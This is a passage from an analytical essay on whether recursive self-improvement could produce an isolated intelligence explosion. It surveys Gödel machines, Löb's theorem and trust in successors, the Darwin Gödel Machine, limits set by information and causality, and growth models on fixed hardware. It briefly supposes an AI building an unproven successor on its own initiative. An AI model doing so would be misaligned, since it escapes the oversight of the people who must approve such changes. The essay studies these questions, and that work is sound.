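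Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". If the machine does not rewrite itself now, it will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is worth more than carrying on also shows that it is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber's proof assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The result also depends on the axioms being true, because a machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

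Some proofs of this kind would be easy. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the machine only has to press a lever repeatedly, and an initial program that begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine would do better to stop the set-up and start pressing. The machine also doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. If doubling the speed of a subroutine takes a moment and the machine will run for years, the change is worth making whatever the precise benefit.

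But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. He does not see Rice's theorem as an obstacle, because the theorem covers infinite ranges of cases and a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. He also writes that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong as a description of engineering, since people routinely adopt changes based on test results. The Gödel machine can also use test results, but it must still prove from its axioms that, given those results, the rewrite is worthwhile. Nobody has axioms that can prove that a change to a large language model will make it a better programmer.

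### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955 creates another difficulty for a machine that requires proof when its successor will also rely on proofs. In the compact version given in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X.

Surprisingly, a consistent system cannot prove, in general, that its own proofs are reliable. To do so, it would have to prove "if X is provable, then X" for every statement X, including 0 = 1. But a system that can prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" can also prove that 0 = 1, which makes it inconsistent.

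Löb's proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then X". If the system proves S, it can also prove that S is provable, and together these give X. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, then X is provable. Combined with the assumption "if X is provable, then X", this gives "if S is provable, then X", which is S itself. The system has therefore proved S, so S is provable, and X follows.

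Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in 2013. The problem arises when an AI that acts only after proving an action safe considers building a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. It cannot check every action the successor will take, because the successor will face unforeseen situations. It must instead prove in general that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, and that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But the successor uses the same proof system, so to prove the second claim the AI would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out.

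As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the result, an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. A series of agents that each required such a proof would lose mathematical power at every step. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) says the same problem arises when a machine modifies itself, because the machine cannot affirm that even its existing reasoning is sound.

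Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the Gödel machine has proved that a rewrite is useful. Löb's theorem makes that proof much harder to find when the rewrite's benefit depends on trusting whatever the new proof searcher goes on to prove. This difficulty doesn't arise for the lever or the faster subroutine, whose consequences the machine can work out directly.

One way around the obstacle is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers a successor that takes no actions and only proves theorems for its maker. The maker can then check each proof line by line without having to trust the prover. A machine that modifies itself could similarly make part of its code off limits, such as the part that checks proofs, but then that part can never improve.

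Other authors change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, because they include the rules used in Löb's proof. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this problem and, it argues, still give a defensible account of how people know and believe things.

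A third approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not stop an agent that reasons in probabilities. Such an agent might be 99% confident in its successor, which is often enough to justify building it. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, which researchers call "tiling". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

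The obstacle applies only to AIs that refuse to build a successor without proof that it is trustworthy. If an AI could build a better successor but declined for lack of proof, that would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's terms. A less careful AI would build it anyway, just as companies release AI systems that nobody has proved safe. So Löb's theorem makes it harder to guarantee that an intelligence explosion would go well, but it does little to prevent one.

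### Testing instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool that seems obviously useful to a programming system may suit one set-up but can confuse a system working with another.

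Their machine begins as a single coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for reading, writing and running code. Only the Python code around the model changes. This code determines which tools the agent has and how it goes about a task. In each round, the machine picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines records of its test performance, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code. The machine then tests the resulting agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

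The machine is more likely to select agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection because a change that lowers the score may prove useful later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, which consists of Python tasks in existing software projects, and 80 on the Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

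| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, with the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The gains carried over to models and tasks not used in the search, so they were not specific to one benchmark. Many came from improvements that a human programmer might have made. The machine learned to view a file by lines, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a problem.

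Testing has its own weaknesses. During the search, the best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of a sample of 50 tasks, but it solved only 30.7% of the full set. Some drop is expected, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. Most SWE-bench agents were tested on only 60 tasks. With that few, chance alone moves a score of 50% up or down by about six points, so what looks like a small improvement could easily be luck.

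In one comparison, the researchers intervened on the designer by having the original agent make all the modifications, however good the later agents became. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full machine kept improving. This is good evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires. Removing the archive also hurt performance, because one bad modification then made every later one harder.

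The recursion is still narrow. The researchers fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the machine could not change them. It also could not train a better model, so the model's ability limited what it could achieve. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result was comparable to the best human-designed open-source agent but worse than the best commercial ones. The design also assumes that an agent which solves more programming problems is better at modifying itself. This link is weaker on Polyglot, because one model made the modifications and a different one attempted the test problems.

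Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, since an agent with a middling score may have excellent descendants. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the tests evolve along with the agents. This removes the limit of a fixed benchmark, but a rising score may then be due to an easier test.

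In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the evaluator is the common bottleneck. They rank evaluation methods by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and report that self-improvement has been strongest where evaluation is strongest. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed, outside standard. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

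### An introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different kind of limit. They start from John von Neumann's idea that there is a critical size for machines that build machines. Below it, each machine can make only simpler ones, while above it the process "can become explosive". They suggest that for AI the threshold is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Systems above this threshold could keep improving, while the rest would stall or degrade.

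A program can simulate itself without paradox. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own full text and do any computation on it. The simplest example is a "quine", a program that prints itself. The authors describe a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and produces a modified version that does the same. They show that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine if the evaluator accepts only rewrites that come with a proof of benefit.

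Their formal conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-*modification* only if it starts with this architecture. This is weaker than the informal claim, because a modification can make a system worse. They acknowledge that the conjecture does not guarantee rising performance.

According to the completeness theorem, one of two supporting theorems, a program of this type can in principle eventually turn itself into any program. But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order of length. To reach a particular text of only 1,000 bits, the program might have to go through about 2^1000 others, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the program would find a better version of itself in any useful time.

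The necessity theorem states that any finite system with "complete directed self-modification", meaning that it can write any content into any part of itself, must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading that description. Improvement requires much less, since a system can get better by changing only the parts it understands. The theorem also excludes systems that get their own code from outside, although an ordinary program can open the file that contains its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its code in this way, and it improved even though it depends on external scaffolding.

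The paper relies on a review of other people's experiments for evidence about current systems. It concludes that language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy knowledge of themselves. The studies conflict on whether models know anything about themselves that an outside observer could not work out. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage.

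Even if models lack introspection, that may not be what stops them from improving. The paper cites systems whose self-corrections level off after a few rounds, but it also mentions other causes, such as the absence of reliable outside feedback and the damage done by training models on their own output. The paper acknowledges that this damage would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. A proper test would vary how well a system can predict itself, keep everything else the same, and measure how long it continues to improve. The paper includes no such experiment, so the threshold remains a conjecture.

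In the 2012 symposium, Igor Aleksander claimed that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, without anyone first understanding the human mind. Similarly, an AI that builds a new successor instead of editing itself might not need to understand itself first. In Conitzer's small trial, an AI system trained a language model from scratch without needing to read its own weights.

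## Can a system learn what it needs without acting on the world?

A system that builds and tests successors also needs something to learn from. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a language model, a set of programming problems and tests to check its answers, all made by people. Under the isolation claim, a program receives no data or equipment while it runs, but the claim doesn't specify how much the program starts with. An isolated program could start with only the rules of chess or with most of the text on the internet. The claim is far more plausible if the program starts with the text, so its truth depends on how much a program can work out from what it already has.

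### What computing can add

A standard argument from information theory suggests that computing adds almost nothing. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. If a deterministic program f turns x into f(x), then

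K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x or f. To see why, take the shortest program that prints x and the shortest version of f, and add a few instructions that feed the output of one into the other. The result is a program that prints f(x), and the shortest program that prints f(x) cannot be longer than this one.

The same reasoning applies to an isolated program that runs for years. Anyone who has its starting text and knows how many steps it has taken can recreate its whole memory by running it again. So the memory can be more complex than the starting text by little more than the number of bits needed to write down the step count. For a trillion trillion steps, that is about 80 bits, the size of a ten-letter word at eight bits a letter.

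But Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of knowledge. It is highest for random noise, which contains nothing to learn, and it ignores how long a program takes to run. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a complete list of best moves has hardly any complexity beyond that of the rules. Yet a player with the list would beat one who had only the rules.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption that whoever uses the information can compute without limit. They propose a measure for learners who cannot. Among all the programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

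|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ],

where X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data with the help of P's predictions. The length of the winning program is the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the amount of structure that a learner could extract within the time limit. The remaining bits are noise as far as that learner is concerned.

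Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models almost immediately learned rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, because its patterns are complicated but partly predictable. All three rules are tiny programs that ran for the same number of steps, yet only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. So a learner can gain a great deal from data produced by a very short program, though most short programs may produce nothing of interest. Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure in the data, and Finzi and colleagues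 warn that this structure may be irrelevant to any particular task.

Computing cannot get round a related limit, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a program starts with, and Y anything the program computes from X. Then

I(Y ; W) ≤ I(X ; W),

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. If a coin has landed in the next room, an isolated program has an even chance of guessing which way up it is, however long it thinks.

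Few interesting facts are as unconnected to other facts as the one about that coin. For example, the strength of a new alloy depends on its atoms, so a program that started with the right equations of physics might be able to calculate it. Whether a program needs to observe the world therefore depends partly on how much it can compute. A program that starts with the scientific literature may have a great deal left to deduce from it.

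### Games and code

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic example of a program that learned without outside data. It learned chess as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
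3. AlphaZero plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network then guides the next search.

Once trained, AlphaZero relied more on judgement than on speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it defeated, searched 70 million. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and going through them all at AlphaZero's speed would take more than 10^34 years. The rules contained all the information from the start, and AlphaZero used computation to turn a small part of it into skill.

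People gave AlphaZero a learning algorithm, a network design and the rules, including how to tell who has won, but no human games and very little advice about strategy. The same design learned chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* points out that it did not even use the symmetries of the Go board. This is about as close to the isolation claim as any well-known system has come. But it worked because the rules of chess contain everything that matters for winning, which is true of hardly anything outside games and mathematics.

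Programming comes fairly close, because a computer can run code and show what it does. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that sets itself coding problems and tries to solve them. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, a deduction problem gives the model the program and the input 3, and the model has to predict the output, 7. An abduction problem gives it the program and the output, and it has to find an input that would produce that output. An induction problem gives it some inputs and outputs, and it has to write the program. A code executor runs the programs to check the answers. Training rewards the model for solving problems and for setting itself problems it can learn from.

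The model improved at both programming and mathematics without any training problems written by people. However, Chen and colleagues note that the "zero-data" approach begins with a base model, a language model that has already been through its general training. That training uses an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of code. People also supplied the programming language and the executor. The experiment supports the idea that a program that has already learned a lot from people can improve in isolation, but it is much weaker evidence that a program could reach the same level starting from a handful of rules, as AlphaZero did in chess.

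The executor also checks only what a program does, such as turning 3 into 7, and not whether anyone would want a program that does this.

Models do much worse when they have no independent check. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, did less to correct errors of meaning, and pulled each draft towards the reviser's own way of writing. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Huang and others that language models without outside feedback are largely unable to correct their own reasoning and can make it worse.

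### Learning from one's own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, studies mathematically what happens when a model trains on what it has written. Let P be the distribution of real data, meaning how often each possible text occurs, and let Q_t be the distribution of texts that the model produces in round t. The next model learns to imitate the mixture

α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t,

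where α_t is the share of fresh real data in that round. If there is no fresh data and the learner is perfect, the next model is an exact copy of the last one. It gets neither better nor worse.

Actual training uses a limited sample, which can make a model trained on another model's outputs less varied. Suppose that a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and that its successor trains on a thousand of them. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If the successor reproduces only what is in its sample, the phrase is then permanently lost. Under the same assumption, when each model trains on 100 outputs of the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ halves about every 69 rounds.

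Zenil's proof that diversity declines assumes a learner flexible enough to fit its sample this closely. A language model generalises, so it can produce phrases that were not in its training data and may lose variety more slowly.

A small but steady supply of real data leads to a very different result. If a constant share α of the data in each round is real and the learner is ideal, the model after t rounds is a mixture of the real distribution, with weight 1 − (1 − α)^t, and the original model, with weight (1 − α)^t. With 5% real data in each round, the real distribution makes up 92% of the model after 50 rounds. An isolated program cannot collect fresh data, but it can reuse the real data it started with in every round, which should limit the drift but adds no new facts.

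An early version of Zenil's paper presented collapse as inevitable once the share of real data shrinks to nothing. It also rejected verification, the usual remedy, claiming that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended language and reasoning. In the more careful later version, Zenil writes that a finite model training on its own output "may drift or lose diversity", and accepts that a model can improve if it runs its code against a trusted benchmark, submits its proofs to a sound proof checker, plays a formal game or measures something in the world.

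Zenil does not count any of these systems as closed. But a proof checker or the rules of a game can run on the same computer as the learner, and such a system would still be isolated because it does not act on the outside world. Zenil's argument requires only a standard that is independent of the model's own judgments. Imitation alone is therefore a poor route to an intelligence explosion, but the argument does not rule one out in an isolated system that contains a reliable standard.

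Zenil also tested learners on hidden rules that generate sequences of zeros and ones. The learners started with only eight digits from each of 48 rules and had to identify those rules from a pool of 11,250. Over 14 rounds, one learner added its own predictions to its evidence. It ended up predicting 54% of later digits correctly, little better than chance. Another learner received one true digit per round, from a random position, and reached 99%. Both agreed perfectly with all the evidence they had accepted, so checking their internal consistency would not have shown that the first had learned nothing.

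The isolated learner could hardly have done better, because eight binary digits distinguish at most 256 cases, far too few to single out one rule out of 11,250. Fourteen more true digits raise the number of cases to about four million.

Another part of the experiment shows what computing can do with a fixed set of observations. After 16 digits, an average over all the rules that still fitted predicted 75% of the next 64 digits, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. However, the averaging method had a large advantage because its pool of rules always included the right one, which a scientist can't count on.

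Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument about prediction. A predictor can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Accuracy stops improving once the calculation is exact, and hardware limits speed. The predictor also has no intelligent way to improve the assumptions it holds before seeing any evidence. Further improvement therefore requires better data, which it must collect by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone is unlikely, though he does not call his argument decisive.

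The limits may be a very long way off, which weakens this argument. No computer can calculate chess perfectly, yet AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play. Benthall's point about data is stronger, because a better algorithm cannot supply a fact missing from the data.

### What a record of the past leaves open

Some of the facts missing from data are about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Questions of *association* are about which things occur together, such as whether training runs that used a certain method succeeded more often. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if somebody imposed the method. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a failed run would have succeeded with the method.

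Suppose an AI company has a log of 100 training runs, half with large computing budgets and half with small ones. Large runs succeed 80% of the time and small runs 20%, whether or not they use method X. The researchers with large budgets also happened to like X.

| Budget | Runs with X | Successes with X | Runs without X | Successes without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Small | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
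| All runs | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

A program that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that X more than doubles the chance of success. If the company now imposed X on every run without changing the budgets, the success rate would be

P(success | do(X)) = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5,

where "do(X)" is Pearl's notation for imposing X from outside. If the company banned X, the rate would also be 50%, so X does nothing.

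Comparing runs with equal budgets would have avoided the program's mistake, but only if the budgets were set before X was chosen. Suppose instead that researchers chose X at random, that X made the early stages of a run look promising, and that managers gave promising runs larger budgets. The log could contain the same numbers, but imposing X would now raise the success rate to 68%, because X would lead to larger budgets. The program cannot tell from these figures which explanation is true, and more runs of the same kind would not help. It needs either information about how the budgets were set or an experiment.

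Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that in almost every causal model, complete data from one of Pearl's levels leave some questions at the next level unanswered. Here, "almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, much as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain not to be exactly one half.

Experiments do not answer every counterfactual question either. Suppose a company decides by coin toss which runs use X, and half the runs in each group succeed. The experiment would give these figures if X made no difference to any run, but also if X rescued every run that would have failed and ruined every run that would have succeeded.

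The theorem allows for some causal knowledge to be gained without a new experiment. A person who knows that the budgets came first can work out the effect of X from the old log, but that knowledge has to come from outside the table. Zenil describes the underlying difficulty as a "logical gap" between matching observations and choosing among the mechanisms that could have produced them.

### What capable agents must already know

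Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that a system can't become very capable by learning patterns without causes. They considered agents that make good decisions even after something changes their environment, such as a doctor who moves to a hospital with different patients. They proved that any agent that copes well with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. For an agent that always decides perfectly, the model is exact.

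The proof shows how to extract a causal model from an agent's behaviour by changing the environment gradually and noting when the agent switches from one decision to another. An agent can switch at the right points only if its choices reflect the correct probabilities, so enough of these points reveal the causal relationships. The theorem applies to a simplified setting in which the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the rest of the environment.

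In a 2025 paper, Richens, David Abel and two colleagues studied agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions. In their proof, the agent chooses whether to aim for a certain result at most k times in n tries of an action, or more than k times. Its choices as k varies reveal how likely it takes the result to be. The longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model must be. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have such a model.

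Neither theorem determines how an agent got its model. But if records of association alone usually leave causes open, a capable agent must have relied on interventions or on correct assumptions. Someone else could have made the interventions, a possibility Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023). In one test, an agent trained only by imitating recordings of an expert that changed each variable in a small system to see what it affected, and then used the results to reach a goal. When the researchers later let the agent act, it ran its own experiments and found causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

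This is encouraging for a program that starts with a library of text, because scientific papers and laboratory notebooks describe many interventions by other people. A language model can learn from them both what was found and how to find out more. But although the agent in the study learned its strategy through passive training, it could use that strategy on a new system only because it was free to experiment on that system.

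### Experiments inside a computer

An isolated program that controls its own training runs could determine the effect of method X without a laboratory. It would fix the budgets, use a random-number generator to decide which runs get X, and compare the results. Assigning X this way is an intervention, assuming, as engineers do, that what a program computes affects what happens next. The number of experiments it could run would depend on its compute.

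AI research is unusual in this respect because it studies programs. A small language model trained on a computer is a real language model, so discoveries about it are about the real thing, whereas findings from a simulated protein have to be checked against actual proteins. An isolated program could therefore find out which learning algorithm makes the best use of its data, but it could not find out whether a new drug damages the liver unless the answer already followed from what it knew.

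There is therefore a fairly strong case that an isolated program could improve at AI research, the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The case is weaker for everything else that people expect of superintelligence. The program would also struggle to tell when its improvements no longer mattered in the outside world. It could test how well a successor predicted withheld data, but if all the data contained the same error, a successor that repeated the error would pass.

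A program might design a better chip and test the design in simulation, but a factory has to make the chip before anyone knows how many copies will be faulty. If the program's successor needs that chip, the program cannot build that successor in isolation.

A system that acts on the world could still undergo an intelligence explosion. A better system can choose better experiments, and Zenil suggests that this could itself produce positive feedback. In the experiment with hidden rules, a third learner always asked for the digit on which its leading candidate rules' predictions differed most. It needed about 5.0 rounds on average to identify a rule, against 7.3 for the learner that received digits at random. Choosing digits reduced the number of observations by 30%, but the learner still needed observations to identify the rule.

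### Bodies, surroundings and culture

Some critics think a system needs more from the outside world than data. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, his contribution to the 2012 symposium, Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence develops through a body that senses and acts, and through dealings with other people. He concluded that a mind cut off from these could not raise itself to superintelligence. He expected any great increase in intelligence to come from people and machines connected in a worldwide network.

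The AI researcher François Chollet made a related case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always the ability to live in a particular situation, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive. He also argued that most human ability comes from civilisation, which supplies language, books and tools, and that a gifted person who grew up alone in the wilderness would invent very little. On this view, improving one brain does not lead to an intelligence explosion, because the brain is not the main source of human ability.

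Chollet's argument counts heavily against a program that starts with nothing, but less against a modern language model, which starts with a large part of what civilisation has written down. Thousands of copies of such a model could also exchange ideas and divide up the work, so they need not resemble one gifted person in the wilderness. But they would still lack the part of civilisation that grows crops, runs clinical trials and builds factories.

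Chalmers replied that engineers could build in a body and a culture. He also found "intriguing" Heylighen's point that a machine without values of its own might lack something it needed for growth, so that an explosion would slow down and level off. But according to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason for expecting a machine to lack values was that values require a rich environment. An AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

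This is a fair defence of the intelligence explosion, but it only partly helps the isolation claim, because a robot moving around a city constantly receives input from outside. Chalmers's alternative of simulating the surroundings along with the AI would preserve isolation, but the simulation would have to be accurate. Finzi and colleagues observe that simulated data could replace natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind it. That computer would need the correct laws, a detailed enough starting state and an enormous amount of processing power. Experiments in a simulated laboratory can reveal whatever follows from the chemistry its makers put in, but not an undiscovered reaction that does not follow from the laws they included.

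## How fast could improvement go on a fixed stock of hardware?

An intelligence explosion has to be rapid, so a program that experiments on its own computer might improve for years without producing one. Under the isolation claim, the explosion must also happen without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call this a "software-only" intelligence explosion. All of the progress comes from better algorithms, which get more out of each hour of processing.

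### More researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, each on ten chips. If the researchers find a way to do the same work with half the processing, the same chips can run 2,000 of them, and all 2,000 can look for the next improvement.

The usual model of this loop writes A for the efficiency of the software and Ȧ for the speed at which A rises, and assumes that

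Ȧ = k A^r,

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Exponent r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

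If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A reaches infinity in a finite time, about 3.4 years from the start in the bottom row. Hardly anyone expects A to literally become infinite. Defenders of such models claim only that the curve could fit well for a while, perhaps while A rises by many orders of magnitude.

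In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows where r comes from. He starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas that get harder to find as A rises. If L stays the same, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so A's percentage growth rate always falls as A rises.

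With AI researchers, L does not stay the same. If AIs do all the research on an amount of compute C, the quantity of labour is L = C × A, as in the example of the 10,000 chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

On a fixed stock of hardware, δ C^λ is a constant, so this is the first equation again with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. If λ is 0.5, progress speeds up when β is 0.3 (r = 1.2) and slows when β is 0.8 (r = 0.7).

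This derivation assumes that AIs can already replace every human researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes that assumption by including some tasks that only people can do. In its model, a 1% advance in technology raises the research that AIs do per unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The second effect matters because the tasks depend on one another. If AIs do nine-tenths of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project still takes a tenth of the original time, however many AIs there are.

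### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad bases much of his case against an intelligence explosion on the effect that β represents. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily, but those that remain are deeper and warier, and each catch takes longer. He gives three examples:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
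- Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Chips kept improving at the rate known as Moore's law, a doubling of capacity about every two years, only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

Thorstad also thinks that a prediction of an explosion needs unusually strong evidence, because the predicted growth is so extreme. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth in the past is weak evidence for such a curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection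 in which the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The warning about extending curves is a good one, but the three examples show only that β is above zero, which Jones's model already assumes. The software-only argument depends on whether β is greater than λ, and the figure for chips supports that argument. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and research effort had to rise eighteenfold to keep up that pace, which is about 14% more effort for each doubling. In the software-only model, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour. If chip research had worked that way, the labour would have grown much faster than the difficulty, with β only about a fifth of λ.

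Defenders of the software-only model rely on this extra labour. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote one of the main defences in 2025, accept that better software alone does not make further progress easy enough for it to accelerate. Tom Cunningham and his colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Eth and Davidson's estimates point to acceleration only with an additional feedback loop. AI researchers would provide one by improving the software they run on.

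Chips are not software, so it would be better to have a figure for AI itself. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, and a result above 1 favours acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both rates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth vary more. In one, the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. In another it falls threefold, and in a third, which covers the whole training process instead of just its first stage, it falls tenfold. If research effort has been tripling every year, these estimates put λ/β at about 0.8, 1.0 and 2.1.

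So the same evidence is compatible with either fading or explosive progress. It also comes from a period when hardware was growing very quickly. The study behind the 2.5-fold figure found gains of only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which suggests that some algorithms help only at larger scales. A program confined to its existing chips might miss much of that benefit.

### Thinking and experiments

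AIs that do research need chips for their experiments as well as to run on. If better software lets a company run ten times as many of them, they will have ten times as many ideas to test but the same number of chips to test them on. The effect on progress depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If σ is high, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort F, with K for research compute and L for labour:

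F = [ γ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

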